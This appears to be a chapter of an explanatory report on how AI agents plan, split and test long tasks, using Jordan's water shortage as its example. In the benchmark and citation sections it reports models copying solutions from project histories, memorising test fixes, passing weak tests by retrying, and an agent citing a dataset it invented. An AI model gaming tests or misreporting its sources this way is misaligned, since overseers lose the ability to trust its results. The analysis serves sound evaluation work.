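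The researchers' remedy was to have Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a checklist of sub-goals for each task. At every step, the agent reviewed its history to decide which sub-goals it had reached and what to do next. With the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's own success rate as the agent rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks out of 165. The rate rose from 30% to 50% on tasks in the code repository but fell slightly on those in the Reddit-style forum. Some of the overall improvement may come from additional computation, because the checklist version also does extra reasoning at each step.

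The team also used sub-goals to train a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes the actions that led there more likely in future. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the training gives little information about which steps helped. The new method, MiRA, adds a reward for progress:

r′ = r + α [P(next state) − P(current state)]

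Here r is the ordinary reward for completing the task, P is an estimate of progress between 0 and 1, and α sets how much progress counts. With three sub-goals, moving from the first to the second adds a total of about α/3 to the reward. If the agent goes back and forth, the gains and losses cancel, so it can't collect unlimited rewards by repeating a sub-goal. But P comes from a trained model and may be wrong.

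Gemma completed 43.0% of tasks when trained with MiRA and 35.1% when trained with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method. This difference of about 13 tasks is the fairest measure of what the progress rewards added. The paper's headline comparison, from 6.4% to 43.0%, also includes the gain from training on demonstrations, which alone brought the model to 30.9%.

In one of the paper's checks, about 79% of runs that completed every sub-goal achieved the final goal, so about a fifth still failed. Only 60% of successful runs had completed every sub-goal, and the rest reached the goal by another route. The tasks were on websites, where software can usually determine whether a task succeeded. A list of sub-goals for Jordan's water would probably be a less reliable guide, since the people writing it could not test it against hundreds of completed attempts.

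### Looking further ahead

A checklist tells an agent where it is, but it does not show whether the next step will cause trouble later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this is a basic weakness of step-by-step reasoning. They model such an agent as greedy: in state s, it gives each possible action a a score u(s, a) and takes the highest,

a* = argmax u(s, a)

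The score reflects how good the action looks now and may not account for what happens afterwards. Suppose drilling new wells in the highlands would add 60 million cubic metres of water this year but reduce supply by 100 million next year as other wells run dry. Metering existing wells would add nothing this year and save 40 million next year. A greedy agent, which considers only this year, would drill and lose a net 40 million over the two years, while an agent that also considered next year would choose the meters and gain 40 million.

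Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit. Whenever the score ranks one action above another, they can construct an environment in which the greedy agent earns nothing and the best plan earns as much as they like. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans instead of one, can still discard the best plan after the first decision if it ranks plans by the same scores. Looking ahead even one step avoids some of these failures, but any fixed amount of lookahead fails in the same construction if the payoff comes one step beyond it. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

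One experiment tested agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with questions they answered by following links through a database of facts that was known to contain a path to the answer. As the number of links grew, accuracy fell quickly when the agent chose greedily, somewhat less with beam search, and more slowly with lookahead. All three kinds of agent performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the first step was forced to be a bad one.

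These results are good evidence that early choices matter, but it is less clear that all step-by-step reasoning is greedy. A model that writes out the likely consequences of each option before choosing is already looking ahead, at least informally. Tests of a small model following links also provide little evidence of how well current models look ahead.

Search methods make the lookahead explicit:

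```
for each action that the model proposes:
    simulate several futures that begin with it
    score[action] = value of the outcomes
take the best action, observe the result, and search again
```

In Tree of Thoughts, an early method of this kind, the language model proposes partial solutions, judges them and goes back when one looks poor. Wray and colleagues note that people had to write its prompts for each type of task. FLARE, from Wang, Wu and colleagues, simulates possible futures and commits to one action at a time. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often outperformed the larger GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

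Simulation is easy in a database, where each link leads to a known place. To simulate a well in Jordan, the agent would need to predict how the aquifer and the neighbouring farmers will respond. If the language model makes those predictions itself, a mistaken belief about groundwater affects every simulated future, and searching more futures will not correct it.

### Checking the plan from outside

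Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in their 2024 proposal for LLM-Modulo, which leaves the checking to separate programs:

```
errors = none
repeat up to N times:
    plan = model(goal, errors)
    errors = every problem that the checkers find in plan
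    if errors is empty: return plan
return "no valid plan found"
```

In a related approach, the model writes a formal description of the problem for a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. Wray and colleagues describe a study by Valmeekam and colleagues in which this combination did much better than a language model alone at stacking blocks.

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) takes this checking further in simulated household robots. Its program stores the house as a graph of rooms, objects and relations, along with rules for the conditions and effects of nine actions. The language model proposes a plan, and the program runs it through the graph before the robot moves. If the plan has the robot take a potato from a closed fridge, the program adds the missing step of opening the door. It returns the plan to the model only when the rules do not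 determine the correction.

On 100 long tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 41.2% of the time without help. Sending error messages back to the model raised this to 76.4%, and automatic repair without any messages reached 76.2% with fewer calls to the model. Using both gave 91.8%. The team then compared four models on 100 instructions that each combined two to five tasks:

| Model | Success alone | Success with GAVEL |
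|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

The checker greatly helped even strong current models, and the weakest model with it outperformed the strongest without it. But the models without the checker had to write a complete plan in one attempt and could not react to errors as an agent in an ordinary loop can, so the left-hand column understates what they could achieve as agents.

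The language model was still necessary. A comparison method that planned only from differences between the current graph and the desired one succeeded on 60.2% of the full set of 500 instructions. It failed on exactly the instructions that required an appliance, because nothing in the graph showed that washing a plate means running the dishwasher. More than half of GAVEL's remaining failures came from misidentifying the objects in the instruction, before planning began.

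The household tasks were also designed to be independent, so no two tasks in an instruction involved the same goal objects. Jordan's farms, cities and wastewater plants, by contrast, draw on the same water. GAVEL has a complete list of conditions and effects for a kitchen, but no one has such a list for a country's water system.

A program could still check parts of a plan. It could reject one that repairs districts before ranking them, spends more than the budget or counts desalinated water from 2028. A water account could show that two branches rely on the same wastewater. But a plan could pass all these checks and still fail because farmers won't accept a cap on consumption.

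### One agent or several

Some harnesses divide the work among several agents. Usually a lead agent, the orchestrator, splits the goal and assigns the parts to workers:

```
tasks = lead("Split this goal", goal)
repeat:
    results = run a worker on each task, in parallel
    gaps = lead("What is still missing?", goal, results)
    if there are no gaps: return lead("Write the answer", results)
    tasks = new tasks for the gaps
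```

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system in which a lead agent assigns tasks to workers. The lead agent first saves its plan to memory, because the system cuts off its context if it grows beyond 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). It then gives each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on the task. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. An instruction such as "research Jordan's water shortage" would risk the same confusion.

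On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The system did best on questions that split into many independent searches, such as finding every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. It used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. It also did not give both systems the same token budget, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens.

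Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. They compared a single agent with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and test, using the same tools and a matched limit on total steps. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1% and the single agent scored 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8% for the team. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than the single agent, which scored 56.8%. A team of agents that did not communicate scored 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%.

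Judging from the logs, crafting an item is harder to split among agents than financial analysis. An analyst can look into company filings, news and market data at the same time, but crafting means looking up a recipe, then moving the ingredients, then pressing a button. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could see both immediately. The messages between them used up steps that the task needed.

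Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurt when it does better. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents varies roughly as

0.040 − 0.236 × z

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% accuracy. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the formula suggests. The link between the benefit and the single agent's score does not survive a stricter statistical correction, and the whole model explains only 37% of the variation when tested on data it was not fitted to.

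Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service, using about 7,950 conversations with a simulated customer. They registered their plan in advance and limited the tokens that each system could write. Across the 12 model-and-task combinations in their main analysis, a team of agents scored 28 percentage points lower on average than a single agent. In the two cases where the team should have done better under the rule, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

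But their team had a serious handicap, because its planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use. About three quarters of the planning agent's orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. The researchers built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment, so the result is strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding by Xu and colleagues for other systems, that a single agent with the same tools often matches a team at much lower cost.

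The best-known catalogue of failures in teams of agents is the 2025 study *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faulty system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and poor checking of results. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which covers an earlier stage of the research with 150 tasks, adds that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to solve the problems. Cemri and colleagues also expected that better models alone would not remove all of them, just as a badly organised company can fail even with capable staff.

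In the Jordan tree, a team would suit ranking districts by water lost, because separate workers can collect figures for Amman, Irbid and Aqaba at the same time. They would need the same definition of a loss, or the lead agent could end up comparing leaks in one city with unpaid bills in another. Much less of the chain from well meters to a cap to drip subsidies can be done in parallel. A worker that designed the subsidy before the cap was set would have to guess how much water the farms would be allowed to consume, and its work might be useless once the real figure was known.

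## What makes a sub-task testable

Splitting a goal into sub-tasks helps only if each one has an acceptance test that people can trust. A valid test passes work if and only if it has reached the stated end state. The test should produce a result in time for someone to act on it, and the agent must not be able to alter it. Agents often misjudge when they are done, so an agent's own report does not count as a test.

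Every real test makes some mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 40% of its attempts at a sub-task right, and the test passes 95% of the good attempts and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, 38 good ones and 12 bad ones pass, so 76% of the passes are good. In general,

share of passes that are good = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of attempts that are good, s is the share of good attempts that pass, and f is the share of bad attempts that pass. If the agent got only 10% of its attempts right, the same test would pass 9.5 good ones for every 18 bad ones, and only about a third of the passes would be good. A pass therefore means less on the sub-tasks that the agent finds hardest.

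### Five kinds of test

The table ranks the common kinds of test by how objective they are and how easily other people can repeat them.

| Kind of test | Water sub-task | Time to an answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Forecast the inflow to a reservoir | Minutes | Future years may differ from past ones |
| Simulation | Find leaks in a model of a pipe network | Minutes to hours | The model leaves things out |
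| Measured outcome against a comparison group | Cut household water use | Months | The result may not hold elsewhere |
| Expert grading | Judge a draft tariff for farms | Hours to weeks | Experts disagree |
| Grading by another model | Check the draft for missing parts | Minutes | A good-looking draft may score too well |

The ranking is not absolute. A trial in real homes is slower and noisier than a simulation, but it measures what people actually do, so it should carry more weight if the two disagree.

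A program can test an inflow forecast by withholding the last few years of river records, running the agent's forecasting code on the earlier ones and comparing the results with the withheld records. A common score is 1 − E/E₀, where E is the average squared error of the forecast and E₀ is that of a simple rule, such as always predicting the average for the month. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the rule. The test can still mislead if a new dam upstream has changed the river since the records began.

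In a simulated pipe network, testers know where every leak is, which no real utility does. *Battle of the Leakage Detection and Isolation Methods* (Vrachimis, Eliades and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition based on a city in Cyprus. The simulated network had 905 pipe segments but only 33 pressure sensors. Eighteen teams received two years of sensor readings, a list of repairs from the first year and a deliberately inexact model of the network. They had to find 23 leaks in the second year's data.

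A detection counted if it was within 300 metres of a leak and made during the leak's lifetime. Each counted detection earned the value of the water saved, at €0.80 per cubic metre, minus up to €500 for the repair crew's search. For example, catching a leak of 10 cubic metres an hour 30 days before it would otherwise have ended saves 7,200 cubic metres, worth €5,760. If the team's location is 100 metres off, the search costs €167, which leaves €5,593.

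The best team found 13 leaks and scored €264,873, about half of the perfect score. Two other teams each found 10 leaks, but one raised a single false alarm and scored €210,773, while the other raised 210 false alarms and scored €39,381. A test that only counted leaks found would have rated those two teams equally and given an agent an incentive to report leaks everywhere. The simulation left out faulty sensors, late data and new bursts caused by repairs, so a method that does well in it still needs a trial in a real district.

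No quick test can show whether farmers consent to a tariff. An expert can say whether a tariff looks fair, and a language model can play the part of a farmer, but neither can consent for the people who would pay. A signed agreement or a vote would be better evidence, though some farmers might agree and then drill unlicensed wells. The strongest evidence would be several seasons of paid bills and metered pumping, which would be available only after the government had introduced the tariff.

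### A trial with water bills

Household water use is much easier to test, because utilities already meter it. *Using Non-Pecuniary Strategies to Influence Behavior* (Ferraro and Price, 2011) describes a trial run with the water utility of Cobb County, near Atlanta, on about 107,000 households. The researchers randomly chose three groups of about 11,700 households each. The first group received a sheet of water-saving tips, the second received the tips and a letter asking them to save water, and the third received the tips and a letter comparing their use in the previous summer with the county's median. The other 71,800 households received nothing and were the comparison group.

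The utility sent the letters in late May 2007 and a second tip sheet four weeks later, then read the meters for June to September. Households that received the comparison used 4.8% less water than those that received nothing, a saving of about 1,740 gallons (6,600 litres) each. Tips alone saved about 1% at most.

The comparison group mattered because water use fell that summer whether or not households received a letter. Use fell 12% from the previous summer in households sent the strongest letter and 8% in those sent none. An agent that compared only before and after would have estimated the letter's effect at more than twice its real size.

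The groups had to be large because households differ so much. The utility wanted a 90% chance of detecting a fall of 2%. For a trial like this, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is roughly

3.24 × σ × √(1 − ρ²) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of household use, ρ is the correlation between a household's use in one year and the next, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor 3.24 comes from the 90% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false positive. With a standard deviation of 29,250 gallons, the utility's assumed correlation of 0.7, and planned groups of 11,600 and 69,600, this gives about 680 gallons, or 1.9% of average summer use.

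Sending the strongest letter to every household would have cost $0.575 per 1,000 gallons saved. Ferraro and Price estimated a total saving of 186 million gallons, so the letters would have cost about $107,000, or a dollar per household. At the same rate, the letters for the three treated groups in the trial would have cost around $35,000, not counting the researchers' time. A full programme would also have reduced the utility's revenue by $1.2 to $1.3 million, a serious loss for any utility that already struggles to cover its costs.

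Four months of readings were enough to show an effect, but it shrank from 5.6% in June to 3.6% in September. It also may not carry over to other places. *Social comparisons, household water use, and participation in utility conservation programs* reports trials in three utilities, with a 5% reduction in two and no statistically significant effect in the third. Even a measure that works may not be worth its cost. The Cato Institute's *Do Water Audits Work?* estimates that, to justify a different letter programme, each cubic metre saved would need to yield roughly $8 in other benefits, ten times the price of the water.

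### When the test passes and the sub-task has failed

Software has the strongest acceptance tests of any field where agents do much work, since a computer can run them in minutes and anyone can repeat them, but they still often go wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 faults from open-source projects, each already fixed by a person. The model receives the old code and a description of the fault. A program then tests the model's fix with tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus others that check whether the rest of the software still works.

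*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most of these flaws caused correct work to fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. For instance, one test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention. OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so the rate is probably lower in the rest of the set, but these 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the full set.

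The audit also found evidence that models had not fully earned some of their passes. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models could all reproduce some of the human fixes or problem descriptions from memory, which means they had seen them in training. A test of inflow forecasts for a well-known river has the same weakness if the withheld records are on the internet.

OpenAI recommended a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass, compared with 4.1% in the first review.

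The leading pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% to 14% of the whole set. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

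In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR examined whether software maintainers would accept code that passes tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke something else or did not fix the fault.

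The study is better evidence about how far a pass can be trusted than about what agents can do, because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to revise their code after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

Maintainers sometimes accept changes that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down on its main workload. In most cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown an improvement. Planners can check for the same flaw in a water plan by running each acceptance test before any work starts. If a district already passes its leak test, passing it again afterwards won't show that the work reduced leaks.

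Expert reviewers may also be influenced by who did the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which code reviewers were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if it came from AI rather than a person, even when both had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. A fair comparison of an agent's plan with a consultant's should therefore hide the author, as METR did.

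### How well models grade plans and reports

Expert grading is slow. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, each grader needed tens of hours per report. Developers therefore often use another language model as the grader, and researchers check how often its grades match those of experts.

The results depend heavily on what the model has to judge. *MKA* (2026) gave its grader objective checks, such as whether a computed value was within a set tolerance. The grader for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, chose the better of two pieces of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used a model to score answers to business cases, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used one to score plans for scientific experiments.

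| Source | What the figures measure | Model and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same pass or fail verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | Same preference | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Correlation of scores | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |

The rows use different measures, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared. In every row the model comes fairly close to the experts, but on open-ended work the experts do not agree much with each other. A model grader could reliably check that a water plan has a budget and that the figures add up, but its opinion on whether the plan is good would be about as uncertain as an expert's, or somewhat more so.

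High agreement can also be misleading. When most items deserve the same label, two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four models as graders of humanitarian situation reports, which resemble a water plan more than code does. All four agreed with human labels at least 70% of the time, but only one had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.7. One of the others agreed with the labels 79% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59.

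The choice of human standard also affects how reliable a model's judgements appear. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. In one of them, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators called 97.5% of a model's judgements reasonable, but they had seen its scores and reasoning first, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching independent grades.

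In *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human grader on answers written by people, but failed on answers written by models, which is the more relevant case for agents. By contrast, in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. That experiment used only ten pairs of reports, so it is weak evidence that models can judge AI-written work.

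None of these studies measured whether a plan worked. A model and a panel of experts can agree that a tariff is sensible and both be wrong about how farmers will respond to it.

### When every sub-task passes and the goal has failed

As with drip irrigation, the letters that worked in Georgia could pass their test in Amman without saving any water overall. Taps there run for so few hours a week that households may use more whenever water is available. If households that received a letter used 5 litres less and those without one used 5 litres more as a result, a trial would show a difference of 10 litres even though the city had saved nothing.

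Even a real saving could be too small. A 4.8% cut in all the water that Jordan's towns and households used in 2021 would save about 25 million cubic metres, less than a tenth of the country's yearly overpumping. The aquifers would keep falling at nearly the same rate even though the letters had passed their test.

Aquifers can be measured too, but they respond slowly because they hold far more water than flows through them in a year, and rain can take years to seep down to a deep water table. Wet and dry years also hide the trend. Suppose a cap on pumping slows the fall in the water table by 20 centimetres a year, while the weather moves each yearly reading up or down by about a metre. Even if hydrologists knew the old trend exactly and each year's variation were independent, they would need about eleven yearly readings before the estimated change in trend was twice its standard error. Meters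 on wells can show within months whether farmers are pumping less, but pumping is a proxy for the state of the aquifer.

Judging the whole plan only at the end also makes it hard to learn what went wrong. If the water table is still falling after eleven years, that alone won't show whether the cap was too high, the meters were faulty or the farmers drilled new wells. Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by scoring intermediate steps. They also warn that training and evaluation can share a bias when both use step-by-step signals based on the same assumptions about progress.

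### Is a weak test better than none?

A flawed test is often better than none. In the example at the start of this section, only 40% of the agent's attempts were good, but 76% of those that passed the test were. METR makes a similar point about its own results and does not claim that benchmarks are useless or that people should stop using them to compare models. A weak test is useful for discarding bad work or choosing which plans to look at first, as long as someone checks a sample of the passes with a stronger test.

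A test becomes much less helpful when an agent can retry until it passes. If a bad attempt has a 20% chance of passing and each try is independent, an agent that cannot do the sub-task still has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Harnesses routinely send failed work back for another attempt, so planners should keep a separate test that the agent never sees and use it only once.

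A weak test can also be worse than none if people treat a pass as permission to do something irreversible. An official who knows that nobody has checked an inflow forecast may hesitate to build a dam based on it, but may go ahead if the forecast has passed a weak test. A model's grade is good enough for finding a missing table or an arithmetic error in the draft farm tariff, but it would be a poor reason to start billing farmers.

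## Gathering data and modelling water systems

An agent needs figures before it can rank Amman's districts by leakage or propose a cap on pumping, and most of these figures are in ministry reports, UN databases and scientific papers. A research agent searches such sources and writes an answer that cites them. Other agents run computer models of rivers and pipe networks to estimate unmeasured quantities.

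### From a question to a cited figure

Suppose an agent has to build a water account for the basins around Amman. It first turns this sub-task into questions that a document could answer, such as how much water the licensed wells pumped in 2023. It writes several search queries for each question, preferably in Arabic as well as English, and opens the most promising results. With each figure it extracts, it should record the year, the area, whether the figure means withdrawal or consumption, and whether it comes from meters or an estimate. A figure such as 683 million cubic metres is of little use without these details.

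The agent then compares the figures it found. Some conflict only because they cover different years or use different definitions. Where a conflict remains, the agent should report both figures and explain why it prefers one. It cites the page that supports each claim in its report and decides whether to search again. An agent usually stops when it has answered all its questions, new searches only repeat what it has, or its budget runs out. None of these conditions shows that the answer is right, since five websites may agree only because they copied the same estimate.

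*DeepFact* (2026) sorts the factual errors in such reports by the stage at which they arise. While collecting evidence, an agent may support a claim about one field with a result from another. While analysing it, the agent may misname what a study measured, treat a correlation as a cause, or cite two studies that found opposite trends as if they agreed. It may also present the result of one small study as generally true. A water agent could make all of these mistakes. For example, it might cite a fall in withdrawals as evidence that consumption fell.

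Measurements of how often agents cite sources correctly vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks used to check whether cited pages support the claims. They did for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two tests use different tasks and grading, so the gap between 94% and 65% doesn't mean that agents got worse. Both tests predate the newest models of autumn 2026.

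Even the higher figure leaves many errors in a plan that depends on many sources. If each of ten citations has a 94% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 54%. If each has a 78% chance, it is 8%.

A plan can also be wrong even when its citations are correct. If an agent took an outdated start date for the National Water Carrier from the ministry's plan and cited that plan, it would pass a citation check. Nor can a citation check catch a dataset that an agent has invented and cites as its own, which has happened in field trials.

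Agents have even more difficulty supporting the conclusions they draw from their own analysis. *HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 100 open-ended scientific analyses in which no agent system fully matched its claims to its evidence in more than 18% of cases.

### Why water data is hard to use

FAO's AQUASTAT database is the usual starting point for comparing countries' water use. Its figures come mainly from questionnaires that governments fill in, so their accuracy depends on each country's own measurements. Where a government reports nothing for a year, the database may contain an estimate or an older value. The World Bank republishes AQUASTAT's withdrawal figures, so an agent that finds the same number on both sites still has only one source.

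Many governments don't know how much water farms pump, because wells often lack working meters and some have no licence. Officials may estimate pumping from the area of irrigated land or the pumps' electricity use. Records of piped water have similar gaps. Fasha and colleagues report that Jordanian authorities found more than 45,000 illegal diversions between 2013 and 2020, many of which supplied whole farms or factories. Water taken in secret will be missing from any record that an agent can download.

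Satellites can fill some of these gaps, but not precisely. The two GRACE Follow-On satellites measure small changes in Earth's gravity, which show where the total mass of water is rising or falling. Researchers must subtract changes in soil moisture, lakes and snow to estimate the change in groundwater. The measurements also average over areas a few hundred kilometres across. Jordan covers about 89,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of a square with 300-kilometre sides, so researchers can't reliably use the measurements to distinguish one of its aquifers from another.

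Other satellites take much sharper images, which researchers can use to map irrigated fields and estimate evaporation. But evaporation estimates rely on further assumptions, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre notes that they need calibration against ground stations. These stations are scarce in much of sub-Saharan Africa and in parts of Asia and South America, so satellite estimates are often hardest to check in the places that need them most.

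Governments sometimes withhold data on shared rivers because it would help a neighbour in a dispute. In 2017, during a border standoff, India said that China had not sent the agreed flood-season data for the Brahmaputra. China said it was upgrading its measuring stations. Jordan gets about a quarter of its renewable water from neighbouring countries, so part of its water account depends on what they choose to publish. An agent can estimate the level of an upstream reservoir from satellite images, but the images don't show how much water the neighbour plans to release next month.

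### When two sources disagree

In an earlier example, desalinated water from the National Water Carrier could end Jordan's overpumping if it replaced 300 million cubic metres of groundwater a year. This assumes that the ministry's figure for how much the country pumps, 683 million, is correct.

Suppose 270 million of this comes from farm wells, and the agent finds a satellite study estimating that crops on the same farms consume 280 million cubic metres of pumped water a year. Crops can't consume more than the wells deliver, so if the study is right, the ministry's figure is too low.

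The size of the underestimate depends on how the farms irrigate. Grafton and colleagues give typical consumption as 95% of withdrawal for drip irrigation and 70% for surface irrigation. To consume 280 million, the farms would therefore have to pump about 295 million with drip irrigation or 400 million with surface irrigation.

| Million cubic metres a year | Ministry's figure | Satellite study, all drip | Satellite study, all surface |
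|---|---|---|---|
| Farm wells | 270 | 295 | 400 |
| Other wells | 413 | 413 | 413 |
| Total pumping | 683 | 708 | 813 |
| After the carrier replaces 300 | 383 | 408 | 513 |
| Compared with the safe limit of 418 | 35 below | 10 below | 95 above |

If the ministry's figure is right, the carrier alone would end overpumping. If the highest satellite figure is right, the government would also have to cut farm pumping by 95 million cubic metres, almost a quarter of what the farms pump by that estimate. An agent that picked a source without saying so would in effect be deciding whether farmers lose water.

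Before anyone chooses, the agent can narrow the question to how much of the pumped water goes through drip systems. The carrier is enough only if farm wells pump no more than 305 million cubic metres, which means that crops and evaporation must use at least 92% of the water. That would require about 87% of the pumped water to go through drip systems. A survey of irrigation equipment could check this share much faster than meters on every well. But if the satellite estimate were 10% too low, pumping would exceed the limit by 19 million cubic metres even if all of the water went through drip systems, so the survey wouldn't remove all the risk. The agent should show all these results and let the person responsible for the plan decide how much risk to accept.

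### Asking about a river basin

Language models could answer many water engineering questions before they could do much practical work in the field. *Unlocking the Potential* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions from textbooks and professional exams. No model reached 80% on the English questions. Those models are now obsolete, and newer work tests whether agents can use water data and software.

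WaterCopilot is an assistant for the Limpopo River Basin, which Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe share. Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues (2026) describe its two sets of tools in *WaterCopilot*. The first searches policy papers and technical reports. It converts each passage and each question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. The second queries databases of rainfall, river flow, reservoir levels and irrigated land, and can raise an alert when a river falls below its environmental flow. Users can ask questions in English, French or Portuguese, and the answers come with references.

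The team tested the assistant with 30 questions, ranging from simple facts to calculations with current data. Another language model scored the answers, with no human scoring. The answers averaged 0.79 for faithfulness, which measures how far the retrieved material supports an answer, and 0.86 for relevance to the question. The average across all four measures was 0.80. An answer with a low faithfulness score can still be correct, because the assistant's model may have added a true fact from its training. The team also reports that the document search can't read tables or images, which is a serious gap for a water plan because reports often put withdrawals and allocations in tables.

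Vickneswaran and colleagues review other assistants, some of them closer to daily use. ACQUIRE, a British system, searches past reports on drinking-water incidents and drafts response plans. In a trial in a utility's control room, it helped inexperienced staff work out what to do and let experts check their first ideas. Waterbot answers questions from the public in Arizona. Both systems give people information but do not act on it themselves.

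### Working with pipe networks

EPANET is a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency that simulates pressure, flow and water quality in pipes. Engineers have to know its commands to use it. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM-EPANET, which is designed to let people who don't know the commands ask about a network in plain language. The system finds relevant functions in the documentation of a Python toolkit, and a language model writes code that uses them. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, which can try up to five more times.

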